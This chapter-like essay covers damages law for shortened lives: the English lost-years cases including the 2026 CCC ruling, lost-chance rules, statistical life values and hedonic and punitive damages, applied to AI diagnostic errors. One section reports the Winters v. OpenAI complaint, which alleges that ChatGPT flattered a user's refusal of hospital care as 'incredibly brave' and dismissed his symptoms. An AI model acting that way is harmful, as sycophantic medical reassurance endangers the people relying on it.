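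## What courts award when a life is shortened

If the woman with the missed tumour wins her case while she is still alive, the court must decide what the developer owes her for the years she will not live. She has lost both the years themselves and the income they would have brought. English judges have argued about both losses since the 1930s, and they now award damages for the income but not for the years themselves.

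### The fixed sum for a lost life

English courts once awarded damages for the years of life a victim lost. In *Benham v Gambling* (1941), a careless driver had killed a boy of two and a half, and the trial judge awarded £1,200 for his "loss of expectation of life". The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, cut this to £200. The judges thought nobody could work out what a happy life was worth in money, so the sum should be modest. Courts then gave almost everyone a similar amount and occasionally raised it for inflation. The amount was still little more than £1,000 when Parliament abolished this type of award in 1982.

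A claimant can still recover some damages for the distress of knowing that she will die early, but a child cannot if her brain injury is too severe for her to understand what she has lost.

### Earnings in the lost years

Claimants once got nothing for lost-years income either. In *Oliver v Ashman* (1962), the Court of Appeal refused damages for earnings in years that the claimant would not live to see, according to Crown Office Chambers' *Supreme Court Removes Bar On Lost Years Damages For Young Children* (2026). A defendant who left a young worker with one year to live therefore owed less for lost earnings than one who left him unable to work but with ten years to live.

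The House of Lords overruled that decision in *Pickett v British Rail Engineering* (1980). Ralph Pickett had inhaled asbestos dust at work and developed a fatal cancer. At the trial he was 53 and had about a year to live, but he would otherwise have worked until 65. The Lords held that he could recover his earnings for the lost years, less what he would have spent on himself. They were partly concerned about his family, because they assumed that his widow could not sue after his death if he had already won damages. An award for only one year's pay would have left her badly off.

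The Lords disagreed about what Pickett had lost. Gumbel and Arhestey (2026), in *The Supreme Court Allows Lost Years Claims for Children in CCC*, explain that Lord Wilberforce treated earning power as an asset, which the injury had made less valuable while Pickett was alive. Two other judges treated the loss as future income he would never receive, which is harder to defend because he would be dead by the time it was due.

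In *Gammell v Wilson* (1982), the House of Lords let victims' estates claim lost-years earnings too. Parliament soon reversed this, so only living victims can now claim them.

Young children could not claim for the lost years. In *Croke v Wiseman* (1982), the Court of Appeal awarded a boy who was severely injured at 21 months damages for the earnings he would lose while alive, but not for those he would have earned in the years the injury took from his life. Lord Justice Griffiths reasoned that an adult's award could support a family after the adult's death, whereas this child would never have a family to support. The decision bound trial judges for more than forty years.

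### The Supreme Court's decision in CCC

The UK Supreme Court overruled *Croke* on 18 February 2026. The claimant, known as CCC, suffered a severe brain injury from lack of oxygen during her birth in 2015. The NHS trust that ran the hospital admitted negligence. According to New Law Journal's *‘Lost years’ precedent overturned* (2026), she cannot walk, talk or eat without a tube, and needs care 24 hours a day. She is expected to live to 29. The two sides agreed that without the injury she would have had a normal lifespan, worked until 68 and then drawn a pension, according to the court's summary, *CCC v Sheffield Teaching Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust* (2026).

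In 2023 the trial judge, Mr Justice Ritchie, awarded her £6,866,615 plus £394,940 a year, according to Quarterly Medical Law Review's *Quantum Trial in Cerebral Palsy Case* (2023). The two sides had agreed on £160,000 for her lost earnings up to the age of 29. Under *Croke*, the judge could not award anything for the 39 working years after that, but he let her appeal directly to the Supreme Court.

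Four of the five judges decided in her favour. Lord Reed reasoned that damages are meant to put a claimant in the position she would have been in without the negligence, whatever her age. The lost income was her own loss, so her right to claim it could not depend on whether she had dependants or how she might use the money. Only Parliament could treat people with and without dependants differently for social reasons. Lord Burrows added that the reasoning in *Croke* would also exclude adults without dependants, whom the House of Lords had allowed to claim.

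The trust argued that nobody could know what a child injured at birth would have earned. The majority replied that courts already estimate this for the years an injured child will live. The evidence behind the £160,000 figure could also be used for the years after age 29. Courts now have better statistics on average pay and better actuarial tables than they had in 1982. The majority also thought it wrong for a defendant to benefit from uncertainty that its negligence had caused. They could not see where to draw the line between a young child and a teenager, who could already claim.

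Lady Rose dissented. She reasoned that an adult has a work record, but a court can assess a baby's prospects only by making assumptions based on sex, class and family. She thought this unfair to defendants, because a successful family could raise the award, while an unsuccessful one could rely on national averages. She accepted that courts make the same assumptions about earnings during a child's lifetime, but thought the child's need for money to pay for care justified that. That need ends at death, she reasoned, and the NHS would bear the cost of the award.

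The Supreme Court sent the case back to the trial judge to decide whether CCC should receive lost-years damages and, if so, how much. The judge had already said their true value would be "substantially lower" than the sum claimed, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Supreme Court Holds That Damages for Lost Years Can Be Awarded* (2026).

The decision may not last, because nobody had asked the judges to reconsider *Pickett* itself. Lord Burrows hoped a future court would, since a person cannot suffer a financial loss after death, and he quoted a leading textbook's objection to paying "wages in heaven". A later court could abolish lost-years damages or restrict them to claimants with dependants. These objections have force if damages are meant only to compensate, since CCC will never spend the income of her forties, but less if they are meant to deter, because the hospital's negligence destroyed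 that income whoever would have received it.

### Calculating the award

Courts usually calculate lost-years damages with this formula:

**Award = (yearly income after tax − yearly living costs) × multiplier**

The multiplier starts as the number of lost years. Courts reduce it because the claimant receives the money decades early and can invest it, and because she might have died young or been out of work anyway. They take the multiplier from actuarial tables called the Ogden tables.

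CCC's lawyers claimed half of £34,262 a year until retirement, then half of a £17,500 pension. The £34,262 is close to average full-time take-home pay in Britain. The table assumes she is now 10 and would have lived to 88. It discounts future sums by 0.5% a year above inflation, the rate English courts have used since January 2025, and ignores the risk of unemployment or early death.

| | Working years, 29 to 68 | Pension years, 68 to 88 |
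|---|---|---|
| Yearly income after tax | £34,262 | £17,500 |
| Less living costs of 50% | £17,131 | £8,750 |
| Lost years | 39 | 20 |
| Total before discounting | £668,000 | £175,000 |
| Value today | £552,000 | £125,000 |

The award would be about £677,000. The deduction for living costs affects this figure the most. If the judge deducted 75%, the award would fall to about £338,000, and if the judge deducted 90%, to about £135,000.

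Lord Burrows expected the deduction to be high for young children because so little is known about them. Lord Stephens warned against letting uncertainty make awards too small. In September 2026 a High Court judge had to choose between these approaches. Clyde & Co's *Briefing Note* (2026) describes the judge's assessment as apparently the first reported since CCC.

The claimant, JBX, was eight when a hospital discharged him too early after an asthma attack. His heart stopped the next day, and he suffered a severe brain injury. He is now 17 and has a life expectancy of 25½. His lawyers assumed he would have followed his father into a well-paid sales job in the City of London, and claimed about £1.9 million for the lost years. The hospital trust used average pay, deducted 90% for living costs and arrived at £160,345.

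In *JBX v Frimley Health NHS Foundation Trust*, Kinnier (2026) rejected both figures. He found too little evidence that JBX would have matched his father's earnings, recently between £160,000 and £221,000 a year. JBX's older brother also hoped to work in sales but was earning about £14,000 in another job. Kinnier therefore used average pay and assumed retirement at 70. This partly answers Lady Rose's concern about successful families, although a child with good school results and several highly paid relatives might still get more.

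Kinnier considered how the boy's living costs would have changed over his life. An older case put the share of income left after living costs at about a third for a young man living with his parents, a quarter if he lived alone and half once he married. Kinnier settled on a 50% deduction for the whole period and left the two sides to agree the final sum. If the trust's other figures were right, reducing the deduction from 90% to 50% would multiply its offer by five, to about £800,000.

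### What the formula leaves out

The £677,000 award in the CCC example covers 59 lost years, or about £11,500 a year, far below the value regulators put on a year of life. Like the loss-to-estate measure that some American states use after a death, the formula excludes the money the claimant would have spent on herself. Someone who saved most of their salary would therefore get far more than someone who earned the same and spent it all on themselves.

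As in the American elevator example, an early death can save the defendant money. Each extra year of CCC's life would cost the trust £394,940 in yearly payments, and it pays at most £17,131 for each working year she loses. Before discounting, every year the injury takes from her life therefore saves the trust more than £375,000. The Supreme Court's decision reduces this saving only slightly.

### American awards for a shortened life

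American courts generally base a living claimant's lost earnings on how long she would have lived without the injury, and many do not deduct her living costs. In the CCC example, not deducting living costs would double the award to about £1.35 million.

In *Fein v. Permanente Medical Group* (1985), staff at a California health plan mistook a 34-year-old lawyer's heart trouble for muscle spasms. A jury awarded him $700,000 for earnings he would lose because of his shortened life. It also awarded $500,000 for non-economic harm, but the state's malpractice cap reduced that to $250,000.

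States differ on whether juries can award damages for the lost years themselves. Connecticut lets juries treat a shortened life as a loss in its own right. Courts in some other states allow damages only for the distress of expecting to die early. Juries that can award damages for the lost years have no formula for choosing the amount.

### Losing a chance of survival

All these calculations assume that the defendant's mistake shortened the claimant's life. With a missed diagnosis, the patient might have died anyway.

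Suppose a diagnostic system misses a type of tumour, and the delay in treatment reduces patients' chance of survival from 60% to 35%. Out of 100 such patients, 35 survive despite the delay, 40 would have died even with prompt treatment, and 25 die because of the delay. Nobody can tell which 25 of the 65 patients who died would have survived with prompt treatment.

Courts traditionally award full damages if the claimant proves that the defendant probably caused the harm, meaning a probability above 50%, and nothing otherwise. In this example, the result depends on which probability the court uses. Many courts ask whether the patient would probably have survived with prompt treatment. That probability is 60%, so all 65 families would receive full damages. But the claims involve only patients who died, and the delay caused only 25 of those 65 deaths, or 38%. A court that used this figure would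 award the families nothing.

Some courts instead compensate the patient for the lost chance, usually by multiplying full damages by the fall in the chance of survival, here 25 percentage points. The table uses an assumed harm of $4 million per death, so the 25 extra deaths cause $100 million of harm.

| Rule | Each of the 65 families gets | Developer pays in total |
|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, using the original 60% chance | $4 million | $260 million |
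| All or nothing, using the 38% chance that the delay caused the death | Nothing | Nothing |
| Full damages × 25% | $1 million | $65 million |
| Full damages × 38% | $1.54 million | $100 million |

Only the last rule makes the developer pay exactly for the harm it caused. Under the usual proportional rule, the developer pays too little because the 35 survivors also faced the extra danger but receive nothing. If each survivor also got $1 million, the total would be $100 million.

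The all-or-nothing rule weakens deterrence most when patients have a poor chance of survival from the start. If the delay reduced survival from 45% to 20%, it would kill 25 in every 100 patients, but their families would receive nothing under either version of the rule. A developer whose system looked only for cancers that kill most patients would owe nothing for its missed diagnoses. The rule would favour the developer in every such case, so the errors in damages would not average out.

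Proportional recovery was designed for such patients. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor failed to detect a man's stomach cancer. The jury found that the man had a 37.5% chance of survival at the time of the negligence and put full damages at $875,000. Massachusetts' highest court upheld an award of 37.5% of that sum, or $328,125. Several other states, including Texas, reject this approach.

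English courts also reject claims for a lost chance of survival in medical negligence cases. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor dismissed a lump that turned out to be cancer, and the delay reduced the patient's chance of survival from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords ruled three to two that the patient could not recover damages for the lost chance.

Critics of proportional recovery object that it compensates people whom the defendant may not have harmed. In the 60% example, 40 of the 65 families would receive money for deaths that the delay did not cause. Supporters reply that any patient would have paid to keep the extra 25% chance of survival, so losing it is itself a harm. For deterrence, the total amount the developer pays matters more than which families receive it.

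### When a chatbot gives the advice

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in July 2026 over a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung's arteries usually caused by a blood clot. His case shows how these rules might apply to AI medical advice. According to his complaint, Tech Justice Law's *Winters v. OpenAI* (2026), he began asking ChatGPT about his health in 2024. At first it often advised him to consult a professional, but it did so less often as he relied on it more.

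In June 2025 Winters had several dizzy spells, one of which forced him to abandon a sermon. Emergency staff examined him and said he seemed stable. ChatGPT then attributed the dizziness to a nervous system disorder and encouraged him to recover in his recliner. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". On 13 July he was in intensive care with large clots in both lungs, hours after ChatGPT had assured him that a tenderness in his groin was probably minor.

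Winters survived, but says he lost his career, his ministry and his home. He wants damages for pain and financial losses, punitive damages and stronger safeguards. OpenAI's spokesman told CBS News that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that people should never use it as a substitute for medical care (*ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026).

He alleges that the advice harmed him by keeping him in a chair and away from hospital. His doctors concluded that the clots had formed because he moved so little. They also thought that smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness, in which case a scan in June might have found them. But if he already had clots before he began staying in the recliner, OpenAI can argue that its advice did not cause the original clots.

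The argument about delay could become a dispute over a lost chance. Suppose experts agree that going to hospital in June would have given Winters a 40% chance of avoiding the embolism. Under the all-or-nothing rule, he would recover nothing for the delay, but if the chance were 60%, he would recover in full. A proportional rule would give him 40% of his loss. Florida's supreme court rejected the proportional rule in 1984, and a California appeal court did so in *Dumas v. Cooney* (1991). He would therefore probably need to prove a chance above 50%.

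Even in states that accept proportional recovery, courts have mostly limited it to medical malpractice. OpenAI could argue that the rule doesn't apply to a company that tells users its product is not a doctor. Winters alleges that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence, which would make the comparison with malpractice easier. The case for proportional recovery may be stronger for a chatbot than for one doctor, because the same fault can affect thousands of users. Researchers might be able to show how many extra deaths the fault caused, even if no family could prove that it caused their relative's death.

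If the embolism has shortened Winters's life, the damages for that loss depend largely on when he would have retired. Suppose a 55-year-old who earns $60,000 a year would have worked until 67 but will die at 62 because of bad advice. Under American rules that deduct no living costs, his lost earnings for those five years are $300,000 before discounting. If the advice instead causes him to die at 72 rather than 85, he loses thirteen years of life but no wages.

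## How regulators value a life, and how far court awards fall short

Courts that mainly count income award little for a pensioner's death, but American safety regulators usually value it the same as anyone else's. To decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost, an agency multiplies the number of deaths the rule would prevent by the value of a statistical life (VSL). The US Department of Transportation now uses a VSL of $14.2 million, several times what most families win in court.

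### Where the figure comes from

American agencies rely mainly on studies of pay. Suppose two shipyards employ welders with the same skills and hours. One yard has 3 deaths a year for every 100,000 workers and the other has 13, so the second job carries an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death each year. If the second job pays $1,420 more a year, the VSL is $1,420 ÷ (1/10,000), or $14.2 million. Economists make this comparison across thousands of workers, using statistical methods to separate the effect of danger on pay from the effects of factors such as education and experience.

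That separation is hard to do well. Sunstein (2013), in *The value of a statistical life*, notes that people choosing a job can't easily tell how much of the pay compensates them for the risk of death. If the dangerous shipyard is also dirtier, some of the $1,420 pays for the dirt, and the estimate is too high. If the welders don't know how dangerous the yard is, the estimate is too low. The VSL estimates in nine early studies that Sunstein lists range from $0.7 million to $16.3 million.

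The other method is to ask people how much they would pay to lower their risk of dying next year by, say, 1 in 100,000. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses this question to explain the VSL. A survey can isolate a single risk, such as cancer from arsenic in drinking water. But respondents don't have to pay the amount they name, and few of them have ever thought about how much they would pay to avoid so small a risk.

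Neither method measures what a particular person's life is worth, as Houser and Sunstein (2024) told economists at the Department of Homeland Security in *Best Practices for the Treatment of a Statistical Life*. The VSL also omits much of the harm a death does to other people. Posner and Sunstein argue that the sum people would pay for their own safety doesn't fully reflect their dependants' lost support or their friends' grief. Court awards mostly cover those losses and leave out the victim's own. The full harm includes both, so comparing an award with the VSL alone probably understates how far the award falls short.

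### The figures in use

The Department of Transportation adjusts its VSL for inflation and growth in real incomes (*Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*, 2021), which has raised the figure from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025. Homeland Security has adopted the transport figures. The federal health department tells its analysts to use low, central and high VSLs, and to derive from each a value for one year of life in full health (HHS, 2021).

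A simple way to value a year of life is to divide the VSL by the number of years a typical person in the wage studies has left to live. With 40 years left, a VSL of $14.2 million comes to $355,000 a year. If people discount later years at 3% a year, the value of a year rises to about $614,000.

British figures are much lower. In recent years the Department for Transport has valued preventing a road death at roughly £2 million, based on surveys rather than wages. The Green Book, the Treasury's guide to judging public spending, has valued a year in full health at £70,000. In the earlier example based on CCC, the girl injured at birth, the court formula gives £17,131 for each lost working year before discounting, about a quarter of the Treasury's figure. It gives £8,750 for each lost year of retirement, an eighth of the Treasury's figure.

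American agencies normally use the same VSL for every age. But in April 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, told its economists to test their results with a value of $26 million for people under 18, twice the adult figure. The commission withdrew the guidance on February 24, 2026, and returned to a single value. It objected in the Federal Register (2026) that the evidence came from only four studies, some of parents in Milan and Orlando, and that none of them concerned dangerous products. It also thought it arbitrary to halve the value of a person's safety at 18, and worried that the higher figure would look like an attempt to inflate the benefits of new rules.

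These are good reasons to distrust a multiplier of exactly two. But a single value for all ages is also an assumption, because economists estimate the VSL from jobs that young children don't do.

### The EPA stops pricing deaths from dirty air

The EPA has used a VSL for decades, and the figure is now about $11.7 million, according to a January 2026 news report reposted by the Archive of Political Emails. But the agency no longer applies it to deaths from fine particles and ozone, two major air pollutants. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026) dates the change to January 12, when the agency released its analysis of a rule on combustion turbines. The EPA argued that its earlier estimates had given the public a false sense of precision.

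An EPA spokesperson told Axios (*The fallout from EPA's pollution shift*, 2026) that the agency still considers health effects, and the EPA has said it will resume the valuations once its models meet rigorous standards. The agency did not say whether it would also drop the VSL from rules on other subjects. In *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, Robinson expects the supposedly temporary policy to last, because the agency has lost so much of its staff and budget.

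Robinson, a Harvard specialist in cost-benefit analysis, objects to treating an uncertain benefit as zero. Her example is an earlier EPA rule on fine particles that would cost about $590 million in 2032 and prevent at least 2,000 deaths that year. Even if the EPA's models had overstated that number tenfold, preventing 200 deaths at $11.7 million each would be worth $2.34 billion, about four times the cost.

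Outside researchers still make such estimates. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (November 2026) estimates that the EPA's completed and proposed rollbacks of emissions rules will cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050. For the repeal of the power plant standards alone, the researchers value the lost health benefits at more than double the savings the EPA expects.

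The EPA is mainly unsure how many deaths pollution causes. A court that has already found a company responsible for a death doesn't face that uncertainty, so the new policy is no reason to use a lower VSL when judging court awards.

### What courts awarded in 2001

In a 2004 paper, Posner and Sunstein compared court awards for deaths with the values of life that regulators had used in recent safety rules, and with payments from the fund that Congress created for families of the September 11 victims. Their best source on awards was a federal survey of 2001 civil cases in America's 75 largest counties.

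| | Mean | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court awards for a death | $3.8 million | $961,000 | $705 | $120 million |
| September 11 fund | $2.0 million | $1.7 million | $250,000 | $7.1 million |
| Agencies' VSL | $5.4 million | $5.9 million | $3 million | $6.5 million |

The mean court award for a death was 63% of a $6 million VSL, and the median was 16%. A few very large awards account for the difference. The mean matters more for deterrence, because a company that expects many claims, or insures against them, has to budget for the occasional huge award. But both figures exclude families who lost their cases, and winners often receive less than the jury awarded. Posner and Sunstein cite a study of million-dollar verdicts in which plaintiffs received about 57% of the award. If families received the same share of the mean award for a death, they would have received about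 $2.2 million, or 36% of the VSL.

Posner and Sunstein trace the gap partly to timing. A regulator acts before anyone has died and doesn't know who the victims will be, so it uses averages. A court acts after the death and has detailed evidence about one person's job and family. Courts normally set damages by comparing the victim's life before and after the injury. That comparison is impossible when the victim has died, so the court compensates the losses it can measure, which are mostly the survivors'.

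Politics also pushes regulators towards a uniform figure. Few people notice when one jury awards more for a banker than another awards for a firefighter, but an agency that published separate values for rich and poor people would cause an uproar. The September 11 fund had to combine individual and uniform values. Congress told it to follow tort principles, so the widow of a 40-year-old who earned $225,000 received about $3.5 million for lost income, while the widow of one who earned $50,000 received a little over $1 million. But the fund awarded a standard $250,000 for each victim's non-economic loss, plus $100,000 for each surviving spouse and child.

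Posner and Sunstein wanted courts and regulators to borrow from each other's methods. Courts would start to count the victim's own loss, and Posner and Sunstein expected this to at least double the average award for a death. Regulators would add the losses of dependants and stop using one value for every person and every kind of death. For example, they would value preventing a death from cancer more highly than preventing a sudden death, because people will pay more to avoid dying of cancer.

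Regulators have been slow to vary the value they place on a life. The EPA faced a public outcry in 2003 when it used a lower value for people over 65, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission's higher value for children lasted less than two years.

### Are awards catching up?

Newer national figures are hard to find. *Wrongful Death Settlements* (AI Lawyer, 2026), a guide from a legal technology company, says the latest national study of civil trials dates from 2005. It also warns against relying on a widely quoted average settlement of $973,054, which comes from a private website's unpublished list of cases.

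If awards have kept pace with consumer prices, which rose by roughly 80% between 2001 and 2025, the mean would now be about $6.8 million and the median about $1.7 million. Those are 48% and 12% of a VSL of $14.2 million. Both shares are lower than in 2001 because agencies' VSLs have risen faster than prices. To stay at 63% of the VSL, the mean award would have had to reach about $9 million.

Very large verdicts have become more common. The *Nuclear Verdicts Study* (2024) by the Institute for Legal Reform, a business lobby group that wants to limit such verdicts, counts 115 awards of $100 million or more over ten years. Its median of $21 million is a poor guide to the award for a typical death, because the study covers only verdicts of at least $10 million and includes injuries. The study does suggest that the mean award has risen faster than the median, which a few enormous awards barely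 affect.

### The gap for three deaths

The earlier elevator example, in which a mother, a boy and a retired man die, shows how the gap varies with the victim and the state. The table divides each award by $14.2 million. It assumes that every family wins and collects in full, so each result is the largest share of the harm that the award could price.

| Victim | New York | Colorado | California |
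|---|---|---|---|
| Mother, 40 | 9.4% | 24% | 31% |
| Boy, 8 | 0.1% | 15% | 21% |
| Retired man, 78 | 0.4% | 15% | 22% |
| All three | 3.3% | 18% | 24% |

The Californian figures depend on the assumed $3 million for lost companionship. If a jury awarded $10 million instead, the boy's share would rise to 71%.

At $14.2 million a life, removing the school elevator's 1-in-10,000 risk of killing a passenger is worth up to $1,420 a year. The company would save only $300 a year in expected damages in California, or $1.50 in New York.

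### Is the VSL the right measure?

The VSL suits a company's decision to release an AI system because it values small risks to unknown people, and the company does not yet know whom it will harm. Suppose the release exposes a million users to a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. Ten of them are likely to die, but nobody can identify them in advance. By the time of a trial, the court is considering a particular person who has died, and her family might have given everything they owned to save her. The VSL still suits the company's decision, which it made before anyone could identify the victims.

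The usual value of a statistical life (VSL) suits some AI cases less well. Suppose a chatbot company has strong evidence that a particular user is suicidal, and he faces a 1-in-10 risk of death if the chatbot keeps encouraging him. Wage studies cover risks of about 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and Posner and Sunstein think the agencies' figures are too low for much higher risks. In such cases, they would treat the usual VSL as a minimum and perhaps add punitive damages.

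The figure may also be too low for people who never agreed to a risk. Sunstein gives the example of people who would pay $25 to remove an existing 1-in-100,000 risk but would demand $100 to accept a new one. The first answer implies a VSL of $2.5 million and the second $10 million. Wage studies avoid this problem because the same pay difference measures both what workers demand for taking a risk and what they give up to avoid it. But those workers chose their jobs, and someone whom an AI company endangers without asking might demand more than they do.

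Damages based on an average VSL could make poor customers pay more for safety than it is worth to them. Sunstein (2023), in *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life*, imagines a car safety rule based on an average VSL of $10 million, although poor buyers' own VSL is $1 million. They would pay $10 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk, but the rule could add $100 to the price of their cars. Like Viscusi's insurance argument, this objection is weaker when the victims aren't customers.

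Posner and Sunstein would generally value a death abroad using the VSL of the victim's own country. The studies they cite put India's VSL at $1.2 million to $1.5 million, when American agencies were using about $6 million. A company that expected to pay damages on that basis would have a financial reason to spend only a fifth to a quarter as much on protecting an Indian user as an American one.

Estimates of the VSL can vary as much between studies as between countries. One British estimate in the same paper is $19.9 million, several times the official British figure of £2 million ($2.6 million at $1.30 to the pound). By the official British figure, all three Californian families would receive more than the VSL, but the boy's parents in New York would receive only 0.6% of it.

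If we count lost years instead of lives, at $355,000 a year, the boy's 70 lost years are worth about $24.9 million. The retired man's are worth $3.55 million if he had ten years left. By this measure, California's award covers 12% of the harm for the boy but 86% for the retired man. This method may overstate the difference between them, because under federal guidance agencies should use a higher value per year for older people. But whether we count years or lives, New York's awards for both are a tiny fraction of the harm.

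### Awards above the VSL

Some juries award far more than the regulators' figure. Posner and Sunstein's examples include $15 million for a death from malpractice in New York and $18.2 million for a death in an Illinois car accident, although they suspected that the Illinois jury was partly punishing a driver who was high on drugs. More recently, a Texas jury awarded $640 million to the family of David Loree, a pipefitter crushed by an air-conditioning unit that fell during a crane lift in dangerous winds. According to Expert Institute's *Texas* case summary, $160 million of that was compensatory, more than eleven times the $14.2 million VSL. A Florida jury's 2025 verdict against Tesla over a fatal crash was also far above the VSL.

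A few such awards can make up for many small ones. If one family in twenty received $160 million and the rest received $1 million each, the average would be about $9 million, or 63% of the VSL. But a company can count on paying that average only if it faces many claims. A start-up that expects one death might reasonably plan for $1 million, and an award like the one in Texas would bankrupt it before the family had collected most of the money.

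## Raising awards to the regulators' figure

An occasional verdict of $160 million is an erratic way to make up for many small ones. Courts could instead try to raise the damages for each death to the regulators' figure. They could award hedonic damages, which compensate for the victim's own lost enjoyment of life, or leave compensatory damages unchanged and add enough punitive damages to cover the difference.

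### An economist tells a jury what a life is worth

On December 8, 1979, a police officer in Joliet, Illinois, stopped a car and shot its driver, Ronald Sherrod, in the head. Sherrod, who was 19 and worked in his family's garage, was unarmed. He was giving a lift to a man the officer suspected of stealing from a shop's cash register. Sherrod's father sued the officer, the police chief and the city under a federal civil rights law. Federal courts in that region had already held that an estate could use this law to claim for the loss of life itself.

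In *Sherrod v. Berry* (US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 1985), the father's lawyers called an economist, Stanley Smith. He told the jury that studies put the value of a life at three to 30 times what the person earned. He valued the loss of Sherrod's enjoyment of life at $1.5 million to $15 million. The jury awarded $850,000 for that loss, on top of $751,700 for other losses.

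The defendants objected that Smith's evidence was speculative. Judge George Leighton replied that the rule against speculative damages applies when it is unclear whether the defendant caused a loss, whereas here only the size of the loss was unclear. In *Sherrod v. Berry* (1987), the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit agreed and called the testimony "invaluable". It also pointed out that the defendants could have called their own expert.

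The appeal court withdrew that ruling so that all its judges could rehear the case. In *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), the full US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit ordered a new trial. The majority held that the jury should not have heard that Sherrod was unarmed, because the officer did not know that when he fired. The court did not decide whether an economist may tell a jury what a life is worth.

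### Why most courts refused to hear it

Smith's evidence quickly raised the cost of settling lawsuits, according to the law firm Reed Smith (1998), but many courts then refused to admit such testimony. The University of Missouri–St. Louis' *Hedonic Damages Legal Decisions from 1985 September 1, 2022* (2022) lists their reasons. Often the amount was irrelevant because state law gave nobody a claim for the enjoyment a dead person had lost, as courts found in cases under the laws of Florida, Maryland, Montana and Nevada, among others.

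Other judges doubted the economics. In *Mercado v. Ahmed* (1991), a case about an injured child, Judge James Zagel noted that Smith now relied on 70 or 80 studies, although he had used 15 in *Sherrod* and another economist had chosen 29. Zagel saw no agreement on which studies to count. He added that the studies reported the views of people who knew no more than jurors about the value of life's pleasures, so the jury might as well ask "a group of wise courtroom bystanders". In 1993 the Supreme Court told federal judges to check that expert evidence was reliable, and in 1995 the judge in *Ayers v. Robinson* excluded Smith's testimony under that test.

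A few courts still let economists testify. The court in *Johnson v. Inland Steel* (1992) did so, relying on the 1987 *Sherrod* ruling, which the appeal court had withdrawn in 1988.

Economists were divided too. Frankel and Linke (1991), in *The Value of Life and Hedonic Damages*, accepted that a regulator can use the VSL for a group of people who each face a small risk. But nobody in such a group has agreed to die for that sum, and a court compensating a victim is supposed to value that victim's own loss. Frankel and Linke also listed 24 estimates of the value of life, with midpoints from $460,000 to $11.7 million, and thought nobody had explained the spread.

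Smith, in *Hedonic Damages in Personal Injury and Wrongful Death Litigation*, answered that another economist had reviewed 67 estimates, discarded 20 and adjusted the rest, which then averaged $2.2 million. Smith would subtract the part that represents earnings and housework so that families would not receive it twice. He also argued that jurors given no figures make large errors, which raise the average award because awards can't fall below zero but have no upper limit. Smith has a professional interest in the answer. Frankel and Linke found the adjustments to the estimates shaky and expected that other reviewers would have kept different studies.

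Viscusi opposes hedonic damages because they would over-insure families, but he doesn't think the spread of estimates is a good reason to exclude them. Different groups of workers feel differently about risk, so studies of them should produce different values. The statistical objection also seems weak given that juries routinely put a price on grief without any method. Frankel and Linke's first objection is harder to answer if the award is meant to compensate.

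### Where the law counts the lost life

In 2004, Posner and Sunstein named five states that allowed damages for a dead person's lost enjoyment of life. Georgia, which they did not list, has a rule with much the same effect.

| State | What the law allows |
|---|---|
| Arkansas | A 2001 statute lets the estate claim for "loss of life" |
| Connecticut | Damages cover the lost capacity to carry on life's activities, as well as lost earnings |
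| Georgia | The family can claim the "full value of the life" |
| Hawaii | Courts allow damages for the lost enjoyment of life |
| New Hampshire | The state's supreme court accepted such damages in 1999 |
| New Mexico | Courts read the wrongful death statute as covering them |

The Georgia Code's *Definitions* (2020) forbid deducting what the victim would have spent on himself. Hasner Law (2026), a firm that represents injured people in Georgia, explains that jurors consider the life from the victim's own point of view and include experiences and relationships as well as earnings. In the elevator example, the eight-year-old boy would have earned $60,000 a year for 45 years. In Georgia, that comes to $2.7 million before the jury adds anything for the experiences and relationships he lost, compared with a total of $15,000 in New York.

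In 2002, Mississippi's supreme court allowed hedonic damages for a death, but the legislature soon overruled it. The Mississippi Code's *Prohibition of hedonic damages in civil actions* (2019) now bars them in wrongful death cases. It also bars experts from putting a price on lost enjoyment when the victim survives.

Recognising the loss doesn't bring awards close to the VSL. The University of Missouri–St. Louis' *Legal Decisions Involving Standards for Damages in Wrongful Death and Personal Injury* describes four early Arkansas awards for loss of life. Two were for less than $82,000, one was for $400,000 and the largest, in 2007, was for $600,000. The largest was a tenth of the $6 million VSL that the Environmental Protection Agency had been using a few years earlier. The judge who made the two smallest awards was not persuaded by Smith's testimony.

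Arkansas courts also require some evidence that the dead person valued his life. If someone killed himself after talking to a chatbot, the developer could argue that he had stopped valuing it, and his family would have to reply that the chatbot was the reason.

### Using punitive damages to reach the total

Hersch and Viscusi (2010), in *Saving Lives Through Punitive Damages*, would keep the VSL out of compensation altogether. Compensation would cover the family's losses as it does now. If the company's conduct also justified punitive damages, the court would set them so that the two amounts together equalled the VSL:

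**Punitive damages = VSL − compensatory damages**

If the family's compensation were $1 million and the VSL were $14.2 million, the punitive award would be $13.2 million. If the compensation were $4 million, the punitive award would be $10.2 million. The company would pay $14.2 million in both cases, so it would have as much reason to protect a pensioner as a banker.

*Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015) suggests that the VSL may be the minimum for deaths from product defects. It also proposes legal protection for companies that analyse the risks of their products. Without that protection, if a company used the VSL to decide which precautions to buy, a jury might treat its calculation as proof of callousness, as the Los Angeles jury did with General Motors' calculation.

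The proposal covers only deaths for which punitive damages are warranted, which usually means malice or recklessness. Suppose one death in ten meets that test and is paid at the full VSL, while the other nine families receive $1 million each. The average payment is then $2.32 million, or 16% of the VSL. To raise awards to the VSL for most deaths, punitive damages would have to cover ordinary carelessness too.

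The formula also assumes that every death leads to an award. If only half do, Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier would double the total to $28.4 million, of which $27.4 million would be punitive.

### The Supreme Court's limits

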